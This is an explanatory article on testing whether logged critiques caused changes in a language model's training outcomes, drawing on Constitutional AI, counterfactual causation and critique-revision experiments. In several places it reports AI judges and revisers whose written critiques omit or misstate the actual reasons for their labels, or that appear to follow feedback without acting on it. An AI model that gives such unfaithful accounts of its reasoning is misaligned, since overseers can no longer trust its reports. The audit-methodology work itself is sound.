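# Verifying whether recorded critiques caused the changes in a model's behavior

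## Critique logs and what it means for a critique to cause a change

In language model training, a critique is a judgment of a model's answer, written by a person or another model. Developers use critiques to get better answers to train on, to produce scores, or directly as training text. A critique log stores these critiques with their prompts, answers, revisions or scores. The log may suggest why the model later behaved differently, but an auditor needs experiments to determine whether the critiques caused the change. Training data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behavior, can help.

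The log entry and hedging rates in this example are invented. A user asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take in a day, and the model answers that the limit is 1,200 mg, in doses of 200 to 400 mg. The critique reads "states the dose with no caveat". The revision, the new answer that follows the critique, gives the same figures and adds that anyone with kidney disease, a stomach ulcer or a prescription for blood thinners should ask a pharmacist first. The developers train the model on many such revisions. Before this training, the model hedged on 20% of a set of new medical questions, and afterwards it hedges on 50%.

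The log entry would be the same whether or not the critiques caused the model to hedge, so we can't tell from the entry whether they did.

### How an example changes the weights

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given some text, it uses them to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers, developers feed in a question with the answer they want and measure how improbable the model finds that answer, token by token. This measure is the loss. They then compute the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Every weight then moves a small step the other way:

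θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ(z; θ_old)

Here θ is the model's weights, z is the training example, ℓ is the loss and η is the step size. After the step, the model assigns a slightly higher probability to the example answer.

It also behaves a little differently everywhere else, since the same weights serve every question. Let B(q) be the chance that the model hedges on some other question q. For a single step, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, give the approximation

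change in B(q) ≈ −η ⟨∇B(q), ∇ℓ(z)⟩

where the angle brackets mean: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Suppose the weight changes that make the ibuprofen revision more probable are largely the ones that make hedging about antihistamines more probable. Then the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, the sum is negative, the minus sign flips it, and B(q) rises. That is how a sentence about ibuprofen can make a model more careful about a drug it does not mention. A full training run strings together thousands of such steps.

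Neither formula has a term for a critique. The step depends on the current weights, the step size and z, so a critique can act only by changing the text of z, how strongly z counts, or whether z is in the training set.

### Four routes from a critique to the weights

In the revision route, the critique prompts a new answer, and the developers train on that answer and discard the critique. The supervised stage of Constitutional AI works this way. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained an assistant to avoid harm using a short list of written principles instead of human labels for harmful output. They took a model trained to be helpful and little else, and gave it prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends a (fictitious)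 app. They then appended an instruction to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in the response, and the model wrote a critique saying that the break-in would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. Next they appended an instruction to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the model wrote a revision that advised against getting into the neighbor's wifi at all. Finally, they joined the original prompt to the revision and dropped everything in between.

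The joined pair has the same format as the first prompt and answer, so the loop can run again. Bai and colleagues ran it four times on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, which produced about 731,000 revisions. They mixed in two ordinary responses for each of 135,296 helpfulness prompts, about 271,000 examples written without critiques, and fine-tuned on the combined data for one pass.

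Two of these details would trouble an auditor. First, by those counts, more than a quarter of the training examples do not depend on any critique. Second, fine-tuning started from a plain pretrained model, not the helpful model that wrote the answers and critiques. A behavior change is a measured difference in how often a model does something before and after a stage of training, so the result depends on which of these two models counts as "before". The critique's wording never reaches z. If the critique of the ibuprofen answer had been the single word "bad" and the revision had come out the same, the fine-tuning step would have been identical.

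In the score route, the critique precedes a number or a label. Bai and colleagues also used this route, in the reinforcement learning stage that followed. A feedback model received a conversation, two answers and a principle, and picked the less harmful answer. In one variant, it first reasoned step by step in writing. Its picks produced preference pairs, each consisting of two answers with the better one marked. Another model learned from these pairs to score answers, and its scores were used to train the assistant. Written reasoning tended to push the feedback model's probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, so Bai and colleagues clamped them to between 40 and 60 percent. A scathing comparison that ended at 99 percent and a lukewarm one that ended at 65 would therefore both have entered the training data as 60.

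A generative reward model does something similar in a single output, writing a critique and then giving a score or naming the better answer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that developers typically discard the text and keep the score. Their example is a pair of critiques, one of a redundant but correct response and one of a compact response full of typos, both of which may be reduced to a reward of 0.8. If they are, swapping the two critiques in the log does not change the training run.

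In the context route, the critique stays in the text that the model processes during training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, describes the usual training example as an input, a critique of a first answer, and the revised answer. The model learns to produce the revised answer from the input and the critique. Luo and colleagues used no revised answer. They put the critique before the instruction, between special markers, and trained the model to reproduce the original answer that had been critiqued.

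For the ibuprofen entry, this means the model learns to state the dose without a caveat when the text before the question reads "states the dose with no caveat". It may hedge more later, but only if someone puts favorable feedback before a new question, such as a remark that the answer gives suitable warnings. The hedging rate an auditor measures therefore depends on the text the auditor puts before the questions.

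In the imitation route, the model learns to write the critique. Luo and colleagues present this method, critique fine-tuning, as a counterpart to SFT. SFT trains a model to predict the answer from the instruction, while critique fine-tuning trains it to predict the critique from the instruction and the answer. Every word of the critique counts toward the loss. But no example has a hedged answer as its target, so any change in the model's answers has to come through the spillover between ∇B(q) and ∇ℓ(z).

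Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much of the critique they preserve, from methods that keep all of it in the context to preference training, which reduces it to a single number. They place Constitutional AI in between, among methods that generate many outputs and filter them. It fits there only loosely, since Bai and colleagues trained on the revisions from every round. The ordering is still useful because an auditor has to establish more about the step that used the critique when less of the critique is kept in training.

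### The chain, and how much of it a log can show

Laid end to end, the log's explanation is a chain:

critique → revision or score → weight update → behavior

In the context and imitation routes, another arrow runs directly from the critique to the weight update. In the ibuprofen case, the arrows represent three claims. The first is that the critique led the reviser (the model that rewrites the answer) to add the warning. The second is that training on the revision moved the weights in a direction they would not otherwise have taken. The third is that this movement, together with the movement from similar entries, raised the hedging rate from 20% to 50%.

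Each claim can fail separately, and each can hold even when the critique did not cause the change in the model's behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) recounts a standard example of this problem. Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame, and the purple flame caused the ignition, yet it seems wrong to conclude that the salts caused the ignition. Similarly, a critique might change the wording of a revision's warning from "ask a doctor" to "ask a pharmacist", and training on the revision might make the model hedge, but the reviser would have included a warning anyway. An auditor who tests each link separately needs to follow the same feature through all of them, in this case the presence of a warning.

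Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built software that records training events, evaluations and approvals in a hash chain. Each entry has a fingerprint computed from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint, so anyone who recomputes the fingerprints can detect a later change or deletion. If they match, an auditor can trust that a logged critique existed, that its wording is original, and that it came before the revision and the training run. The auditor cannot use the chain to detect events that nobody logged. Ojewale and colleagues also write that such trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". The second-to-last section, "What a training audit can conclude from a critique log", covers what else a log has to store.

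### Causation as a counterfactual

A counterfactual is what would have happened had one thing been different and all else the same. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea, in which the difference a cause makes must be "a difference from what would have happened without it". In the theory's simplest form, event e depends causally on event c if e would not have occurred without c. For a model that hedges in half of all cases, we need the version Lewis later gave for chancy events, in which e depends on c if the chance of e would have been much lower without c.

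In the running example, hedging rose from 20% before training to 50% after, but these figures don't show how much of the rise the critiques caused. That requires a counterfactual comparison between the trained model and one that went through the same training without the critiques. If that second model hedged on 45% of the questions, the critiques would account for 5 points of the rise, and something else in the training would account for the other 25.

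On Lewis's account, supposing that the critique never happened means leaving everything before it unchanged. The right comparison therefore keeps the bald answer about ibuprofen, removes the critique, and lets events run forward from there. Lewis ruled out reasoning backward from the missing critique, which he called backtracking. An example would be arguing that without the critique the first answer must have been fine, because a critic would have objected to a bad one, and that a model training on fine answers would hedge just as much.

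Li and colleagues turn the idea into a quantity. To define an influence, one has to specify the behavior B, an intervention on the training data, and the training process that turns the altered data into a model. The influence is then

I = E[B(q; θ_cf) − B(q; θ)]

where θ_cf are the weights of the counterfactual model, θ those of the actual one, and E is an average over the randomness in training. That randomness comes from such things as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes it. Two runs that differ only in their seed will hedge at somewhat different rates, so a gap of 5 points between a single pair of runs could be chance.

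Changing any of the three specifications changes the question. Li and colleagues showed this with a logistic regression that classifies pictures of clothing, a model small enough for exact calculation. They ranked the training examples by the effect of deleting each one, and again by the effect of giving each one extra weight. The two rankings differed even though both were exact. So when two methods give different answers about which critiques mattered, both may be correct.

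### Four questions in one

The question "Did the critique cause the change?" doesn't specify what the critique should be compared with. Some philosophers hold that all causal claims have the form "c rather than c* caused e", where c* is an alternative to c. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill from an allergy. Stealing the cake rather than leaving without it made her ill, but stealing it rather than paying for it did not. For critiques, it is useful to distinguish four contrasts.

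| Question | What happened | What the comparison changes |
|---|---|---|
| Critique against none | The reviser had the answer and a critique of it | The reviser has the answer and no critique |
| Matched against generic critique | The critique was written for this answer | A fixed all-purpose sentence takes its place |
| Critiqued example against no example | The prompt and its revision were in the training set | Both are missing |
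| One entry against the whole group | All the critiqued entries were in the training set | Either this entry or all of them are missing |

A comparison with no critique should specify what other input the model still receives, because there usually is some. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains models with feedback that critiques the errors in a solution and ends with the correct answer. Its variant without the critique keeps that last line, so the comparison is between a critique plus the answer and the answer alone. In the ibuprofen case, the instruction to revise remains. If that instruction already asks for a safer answer, the reviser may add the warning even without the critique.

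The same work also has a generic variant, in which every solution gets the same comment: "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." Comparing a real critique with this comment separates the effect of the critique's content from the effect of a second attempt. If the generic comment also produces a warning about kidney disease, then the words "with no caveat" were not needed to produce it, though some critique may have been. A shuffled critique, taken from another example, is a stricter control because it has the length and tone of a real critique but the wrong content.

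Data attribution usually compares training on an example with training without it. *GUDA* (2026), a method for image generators, defines its counterfactual as a model trained without a given group of examples. But deleting the ibuprofen example removes the question, the dosage figures and the warning along with whatever the critique contributed. A drop in hedging then shows that the example mattered, but not whether the same example written without a critique would have had the same effect.

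Claims about individual critiques fail mostly because the effect of one entry is harder to detect than the effect of the whole group. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) observes that with billions of training points, one missing example is unlikely to produce a statistically significant change in the model. The effect need not be zero. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment that removed single examples from a standard dataset on concrete and retrained a small network many times. The results for different removed examples overlapped almost completely, and small differences emerged only in the averages. Calculating such averages takes many training runs. To test the removal of 50 single examples, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 seeds and, for each seed, trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. An auditor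 of a large model will rarely be able to do this, and will more often have to limit the claim to the group.

### When several causes would each have been enough

Even a perfect comparison can mislead if the effect had more than one sufficient cause, which is called overdetermination. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) explains this with a firing squad. Alice's bullet passes through Ben's heart at the same moment as Cynthia's passes through his brain. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither was necessary. If we judge each shooter by whether Ben would have lived but for her shot, neither seems to have caused his death.

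Training data contains many near-duplicate entries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model hedges 20% of the time when trained on neither of two nearly identical entries about ibuprofen, and 50% of the time when trained on either one or both. The true effect of the pair is 30 percentage points. Removing one entry while keeping the other doesn't change the rate, so measuring by removal gives each entry an effect of 0. Adding one entry to a training set that has neither raises the rate by 30 points, so measuring by addition gives each entry an effect of 30, for a total of 60. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this overcounting, in which near-duplicates each look highly influential, yet adding both has roughly the effect of adding one.

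The rival cause may also lie outside the critiques. In Constitutional AI, the revision instruction itself asks the model to remove harmful content, so it and the critique encourage the same change. (Bai and colleagues compared revisions with and without critiques, an experiment discussed in the next section, "Testing whether the critique produced the revision or the score".) Or the same fine-tuning run may include pharmacists' answers full of warnings, which could teach the model to add warnings too.

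One remedy is to remove the rival cause before testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock for cases in which two thrown rocks hit a bottle together. He asks whether the bottle's breaking would have depended on one throw if the other person had not thrown. An auditor could apply this test with four training runs: one with both critiqued revisions and pharmacists' answers, one with only the revisions, one with only the answers, and one with neither. Rates of 50%, 50%, 50% and 20%, respectively, would show that the critiques were sufficient for the change but not necessary. Removing only the critiques would have shown no effect, because the rate is also 50% with the pharmacists' answers alone.

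A critique can cause a change that would have happened without it. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, her throw breaks the bottle, even though Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Similarly, critiques might teach a model to hedge when a later stage of training would have taught it to hedge anyway. Leaving the critiques out would not have prevented the hedging, so identifying them as the cause explains where the behavior came from but not how to get rid of it.

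### Accurate, followed, causal

A reader can use the log to check whether the ibuprofen critique was accurate, meaning the first answer has no caveat, and whether it was followed, meaning the revision adds one. Whether the critique caused a change depends on what the revision and the model would have been without it, which the log does not contain.

In practice, a critique can have some of these properties without the others. Bai and colleagues looked through samples from their largest model and found that the critiques often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. An inaccurate critique can still be causal if it prompts a rewrite that would not have happened otherwise. It is harder to spot a critique that is correct and matches the revision exactly, but had no effect because the reviser would have made the same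 changes without it.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) faces this problem when choosing its training data. A weak model criticizes a stronger model's answer, the stronger model tries again with the critique in view, and a check tests whether the new answer is correct. The paper notes that this check alone may let through critiques that are vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement, so the method also grades critiques against a rubric. The rubric can catch vague and irrelevant critiques, but testing whether a critique was responsible would require the stronger model to try again without it.

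## Testing whether the critique produced the revision or the score

The first causal link is from the critique to the revision or the score. Testing this link takes the least compute because it requires no retraining. An auditor who still has the reviser can give it the same answer with a different critique, or with none, and see whether the revision changes. An auditor who still has the reward model can test its scores the same way.

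### Direct revisions in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues ran a simple version of this test in 2022. They had models of several sizes rewrite harmful answers, either directly or after writing a critique. A 52-billion-parameter preference model then scored both kinds of rewrite for harmlessness. Rewrites that followed a critique scored better when the models were small. The difference was not noticeable for large models, although the rewrites that followed a critique still scored very slightly higher.

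Bai and colleagues kept the critique step anyway, partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent and partly because it might help a model find subtler harms. An auditor should be wary of the first reason. If a large model removes the harm about as well without a critique, the critique in the log doesn't explain why the harm is gone. Many of the critiques were also inaccurate.

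Still, this comparison is too coarse to rule out an effect in large models. The revision request already included an instruction to remove harmful content, and the first rewrite almost always removed most of it, which left little for a critique to add. Bai and colleagues also caution that preference model scores become less calibrated at higher values, where good rewrites score. An average harmlessness score also doesn't measure whether a rewrite makes the specific change its critique called for.

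### Four versions of the same revision

For a sharper test, the auditor keeps the prompt, the first answer, the reviser, the revision instruction and the decoding settings (the rules for picking each next token) as they were, and changes only the feedback. The ibuprofen entry would need four versions:

- No critique: the reviser gets only the instruction to revise.
- Generic critique: "Improve the accuracy, clarity and relevance of this answer."
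- Shuffled critique: a comment on some other answer, such as a cover letter that runs too long.
- Matched critique: "states the dose with no caveat."

Decoding is usually random, so one rewrite per version proves little. The auditor might generate 50 rewrites per version and count how many contain a warning. Suppose a warning appears in 90% of the rewrites made with the matched critique and 70% of those made without one. Then the critique raised the rate by 20 points, but the reviser would have added most of the warnings anyway. The auditor still can't tell from these counts whether the warning in any particular log entry depended on its critique.

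Constitutional AI used several rounds of critique, and each rewrite became the starting answer for the next critique. A test of the third critique therefore has to start from the second rewrite, not the original answer. If the developers filtered the rewrites and trained only on those that a judge preferred to the original, removing the critiques may change which prompts yield a training example, so the auditor should compare the versions both before and after the filter.

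### How much a second attempt explains

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, ran all four versions. Their reviser, the open 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, rewrote its own answers to prompts from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. They trained a second copy of the model as the critic using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each output relative to others for the same prompt. A judge model provided the reward by assessing whether a critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved.

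They then tested the critic before training the reviser. For the shuffled version, they permuted the trained critic's critiques so that no answer kept its own critique. They scored every rewrite and filtered out none. The first answers had an average score of 72.33.

| Feedback | Score after revision | Gain | Compared with no critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 73.30 | +0.97 | |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 | +0.04 |
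| Shuffled critique, trained critic | 72.88 | +0.55 | −0.42 |
| Matched critique, trained critic | 75.11 | +2.78 | +1.81 |
| Matched critique, untrained larger critic | 73.82 | +1.49 | +0.52 |

A second attempt with no critique gained 0.97 points, or 35% of the 2.78 points gained with a matched critique. The other 1.81 points (65%) depended on the critique. A generic critique produced 36% of the matched critique's gain, almost the same as no critique. Having a critique in the prompt therefore made almost no difference unless its content was written for the answer being revised.

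The shuffled critiques make a worse baseline because they left the rewrites worse than no critique did, presumably because the reviser tried to fix problems the answer didn't have. Measured against them, matched content would account for 2.23 points, or 80% of the gain, but part of that is damage from the wrong critique. The damage also suggests that the reviser acts on what it reads.

Kim and colleagues don't report the spread of these figures. In their main experiments, WritingBench scores had standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.14 across three sets of outputs. If these figures vary about as much, the difference between no critique and a generic one is noise, while the 1.81-point difference is much too large to be noise.

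The critique's 65% share of the gain applies to a critic trained to help this particular reviser. Kim and colleagues also prompted gpt-oss-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, for critiques without training it (last row of the table). Its critiques led to a gain of 1.49 points, of which a second attempt alone would have produced 0.97. The second attempt therefore explains 65% of this gain and the critique 35%. A log like the one from Constitutional AI is closer to this case, because the developers prompted a model for critiques without training it to write useful ones.

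### Good critiques, followed critiques and critiques that mattered

Picking out the critiques that seem most convincing can't replace the reruns, because a higher-rated critique isn't necessarily carried out more fully. Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,000 WritingBench prompts. A judge model rated each critique on a ten-point scale without seeing the rewrite, then rated adherence, meaning how fully the rewrite carried out the critique. In all five comparisons, replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion raised the critiques' ratings, by 0.10 to 0.33. Adherence fell in two comparisons, by 0.17 and 0.22, and rose by no more than 0.04 in the other three. Giving the same critiques to a larger reviser raised adherence by 1.00 to 1.76.

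One of their examples is a martial-arts story. The smaller critic asked for a rival character and a stronger mentor, and the reviser mostly obliged. The larger critic wanted the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue reworked together, and the reviser picked up isolated pieces. The larger critic's comments rated 9.00 for quality against 8.33, but 3.50 for adherence against 8.75. (Kim and colleagues selected their examples to show this pattern.)

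High adherence isn't proof of influence either, since a judge will give full marks to a change the reviser would have made anyway.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how common such changes are. They had a model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult prompts. One kind of error was a deleted detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts, without which the command wipes every account. Planting four kinds of error per answer gave them 2,000 flawed answers, each paired with feedback. A reviser tried to improve every answer both with and without the feedback, and a judge model checked whether the error was gone.

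Gemini 3 Flash, the larger reviser, fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. If feedback never prevented a fix, only about one in ten of its fixes with feedback needed that feedback. The log would show feedback followed by the right correction in 95.6% of entries, so a reader could easily credit the feedback with every fix. Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without, so under the same assumption about 45% of its fixes with feedback needed it. Bai and colleagues also saw smaller models benefit more from critiques.

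With feedback from real conversations, the gap was wider for the larger reviser (89% against 70%) and narrower for the smaller one (53% against 26%). These figures are less reliable because the judge agreed less with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.81 for the planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that an overall quality judgment can hide the effect of feedback. They selected real conversations in which the rewrite made with feedback fixed the problem and the one made without it didn't, then asked a strong model which rewrite was better. It chose the one that fixed the problem in 34% of cases for the larger reviser and 54% for the smaller. Bai and colleagues' harmlessness scores were also overall judgments, so they could have missed such differences in their large models. Counting a specific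 feature, such as the presence of a warning, is less likely to miss them.

### Revisers that ignore correct feedback

A reviser can also change an answer without using the critique. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models feedback after each failed attempt and let them try again. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. It classified 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some, and 22% as addressing none. On coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions.

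Identical code is easy to spot in a log, but other failures are harder to see. In one task, a strength coach for women had to turn down a 20-year-old who played on a men's netball team. The feedback required the refusal to cite the user's gender explicitly. DeepSeek V4 Pro reworded its refusal on every attempt but kept citing the netball team instead. Each of those log entries contains a critique and a changed answer, but the change is unrelated to what the critique asked for.

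Yen and colleagues also varied what the critic knew. On a set of specialist-knowledge tasks, they took the grading criteria that a first attempt had failed and counted how many the best later attempt met. Fresh attempts, made without seeing the earlier answer or any feedback, met 36.5% of them. Revisions guided by a critic that couldn't see the criteria met 36.8%, so those critiques helped no more than starting over. Revisions guided by a critic that could see the criteria met 73.8%. An auditor should therefore find out what information the critic had that the reviser lacked. The trained critic in Kim and colleagues' experiment helped without such information, so it isn't necessary, but an auditor should be more suspicious of a log in which one model critiques itself from the same prompt.

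In these studies, some of the fault may lie with the feedback. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed that possibility by using tasks a program can check, such as writing a passage with an exact number of words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, including how many words to add or cut. Across 19 models allowed up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Worse first drafts don't fully explain the weaker models' failures, because Llama 3.1 8B ended up 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points ahead of three other models of roughly its size when all four started from identical drafts. Depending on the kind of task, models repeated an earlier draft exactly in 79% to 90% of failed runs.

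Jiang and colleagues then held the draft fixed and varied only the number of words the feedback asked for. If a model follows the feedback, the change in length should track the request. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request tested, from cutting 10 words to adding 20. An auditor could test a critique the same way by strengthening it in steps, first mentioning kidney disease, then adding ulcers, then blood thinners. If the reviser adds the same general warning each time, it isn't responding to the details.

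The conversation history also has to stay the same across versions. Jiang and colleagues deleted earlier drafts and feedback from the context but kept the current draft and its feedback. Two models that had been repeating themselves on a word-count task then stopped doing so more often on their next try, by 42 and 49 percentage points. An auditor who deletes the history along with the critique would therefore measure the combined effect of both deletions.

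The repetition may occur partly because the failed answer stays in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six tool-calling models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When the context included a failed call and its error message, the models were more likely to write the same call again. The call's probability among four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment to separate the message's effect from that of the call's own text, and found that the text accounted for 83% of the effect. A modern training run is unlikely to use models this small to revise answers, but the result shows why the no-critique version must still include the first answer.

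Gumaan's method is useful because it computes the probability of one fixed string under each version of the context, without sampling. An auditor with access to the reviser's probabilities could do this for the logged sentence about kidney disease, with and without the critique. This would measure the critique's effect on an individual entry, but only for that exact wording, so it would miss warnings phrased differently.

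### From critique to label

In the score route, the critique comes before a label that names the better answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, a method for training generative reward models, define the model's output as a critique C followed by a preferred answer w. Because each token's probability depends on all the text before it, the probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

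P(C, w | X) = P(C | X) × P(w | X, C)

X stands for the question and the two answers. The first factor is the probability of writing this critique, and the second is the probability of choosing w after the critique. The critique can influence the label only through the second factor. But that factor also depends on X, because both answers are still in the context when the model writes the label. The formula would therefore hold even if the model picked the label from the answers alone and ignored the critique.

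The second factor is easy to measure. With the weights fixed, the label's probability depends only on the text that precedes it, so an auditor can change the critique C, keep X the same, and attribute any difference in the probability to the critique.

The order of a judge's output can spoil this test. Some judges name the winner before explaining why, so the explanation can't have caused the label. Others write a long chain of reasoning before the critique. If the auditor replaces only the critique, that reasoning can still lead the judge to its original label. The log therefore has to include the reasoning, and the auditor has to change it too.

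### Right labels with flawed critiques

Several recent papers have measured how often a reward model picks the right answer while giving the wrong reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared pairs of answers and explained their choices. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether the main arguments in a model's critique matched those in the human critique, and counted the critique as flawed if they didn't. Critiques were flawed for 26.10% of the correct choices made by Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.62% of those made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24% of those made by RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a small specialized reward model.

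Wang and colleagues describe these as shares of correct preference predictions, or P(process = 0 | outcome = 1) in their notation, not of all comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer in 82% of HelpSteer3 comparisons, so it gave a right label with a flawed critique in about 21% of all comparisons.

In one of their examples, about the causes of the French Revolution, the reward model wrote that both answers were factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human critic also preferred the first, but because the second was historically inaccurate. Such coincidences are common because, with only two labels, a guess is right half the time. Wang and colleagues found very few mismatches on mathematics problems, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right answer.

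The rates depend heavily on the grader. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, also measured the share of correct labels that came with unsound reasoning, using the same dataset. They had Gemini 3 Pro combine the human reviews into a reference critique and judge whether each model's reasoning agreed with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 12.4%, less than half of Wang and colleagues' figure. RRM-32B, another specialized reward model, had the highest rate, 59.0%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split human critiques into separate reasons and counted how many appeared among a model's top five. The best models recovered about 40%.

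All of these figures compare a critique with a reference, so they don't measure whether the critique caused the label. In the French Revolution example, the sentence about structure may have led the model to choose the first answer, in which case a poor reason produced a correct label. Or the model may have favored the first answer from the start. Even a critique that agrees perfectly with the human one may have had no effect on the label.

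Lai and colleagues take the flawed critiques as evidence that RRM-32B often bases its decisions on unreliable shortcuts. This assumes that the critiques reflect the real reasons for the labels. They have some indirect support for this. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate, but Qwen3-14B had fewer flawed critiques (40.0% on HelpSteer3), and a model trained with its labels kept improving while one trained with RRM-32B's got worse. But the two reward models may differ in many other ways.

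### Changing the critique and recomputing the label

To find out whether a critique caused a label, the auditor has to edit, delete or swap the critique and recompute the label. Suppose a reward model compares the bare ibuprofen answer, A, with the one that includes a warning, B. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text placed before the label | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|
| Logged critique: "A states the dose with no caveat, so B is better" | 97% |
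| Verdict removed: "A states the dose with no caveat" | 93% |
| Neutral filler of the same length | 85% |
| Shuffled critique of two cover letters, verdict removed | 84% |
| Reversed reason: "A states the dose clearly and briefly" | 40% |

The logged critique raised the chance of choosing B by 12 points compared with filler, but B was the likely choice even with filler. The reversed critique tipped the choice to A. An auditor who tried only the reversed version would wrongly conclude that the logged critique decided the label, when the test shows only that a critique can decide it.

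The verdict must be removed from the critique because it alone may determine the label. In Constitutional AI, the feedback model's written reasoning usually stated outright which option to prefer, so its labels were near-certain. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the same thing in judges that fill in a reasoning field before a verdict field. The model has already chosen in the reasoning field and only copies that choice into the verdict field. Swapping in a critique that ends with "so A is better" would mostly test whether the model can copy. If removing the verdict eliminates the effect, the critique still caused the label, but through its conclusion and not its reasons.

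The test includes a filler condition because deleting the critique changes the format as well as the content. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that explain a decision to act or abstain, found that the effect of disturbing the written reasoning came mostly from changes to its format. A reward for depending on the reasoning could therefore teach a model to depend on having some text in that position, regardless of its content.

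Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, show how plain deletion can mislead. They compared the label read from a judge's first token with the label the judge gave after writing its full response. Three Qwen3 judges did not normally begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When forced to, judges mostly picked whichever answer came first. Across 924 such pairs, from all the judges tested, reversing the order of the two answers flipped the forced label 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the label given after writing. An auditor who deleted the critiques on these pairs would see many labels change and might credit the critiques' arguments, when much of the change came from position bias in a format the judge doesn't normally use. The auditor should therefore run every version with the answers in both orders.

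How the developers used the output also affects what counts as an effect. If they stored only the winner, the drop from 97% to 85% changes the training data only if a sampled label flips. If they stored probabilities, the drop changes the data unless clamping erases it. The clamp that Bai and colleagues used would have turned both values into 60%.

### Evidence from related tests

*RFEval* (2026) runs a test of this kind on general reasoning models. It inserts counterfactual reasoning into their output and counts the reasoning as having causal influence if either the later reasoning or the answer changes. This criterion is too loose for auditing scores, because only a change in the label reaches the training data.

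*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measures how often individual reasoning steps are necessary for the answer. When DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled 100 short texts as positive or negative, steps were necessary 14.1% of the time. Asking the model to explain why each step was necessary raised this only to 15.4%, although the model wrote more steps. A reward model also chooses between two labels, so the low figure is a reason to doubt that detailed critiques drive such choices. The reasoning as a whole may still have mattered, because when two steps make the same point, removing either one can leave the answer unchanged.

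There is also some evidence that critique content matters to scores. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) gave reward models critiques written by models of various sizes, and found that accuracy tended to rise with the size of the critic. It compared reward models trained on different critiques, so it doesn't show how changing a critique would affect the individual label that follows it.

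Other experiments leave the critique unchanged and alter something else the judge sees. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labeled answers as new (2025) or old (1950). Judges favored the answers marked as new, but their explanations never mentioned the dates, so the critiques omitted a cause of the preference. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) sets up a similar test and separately measures how the cue shifts the judge's ranking and its explanation. If both shift, the explanation may have altered the ranking, or the cue may have altered both directly. Distinguishing these possibilities would require changing the explanation while leaving the cue in place.

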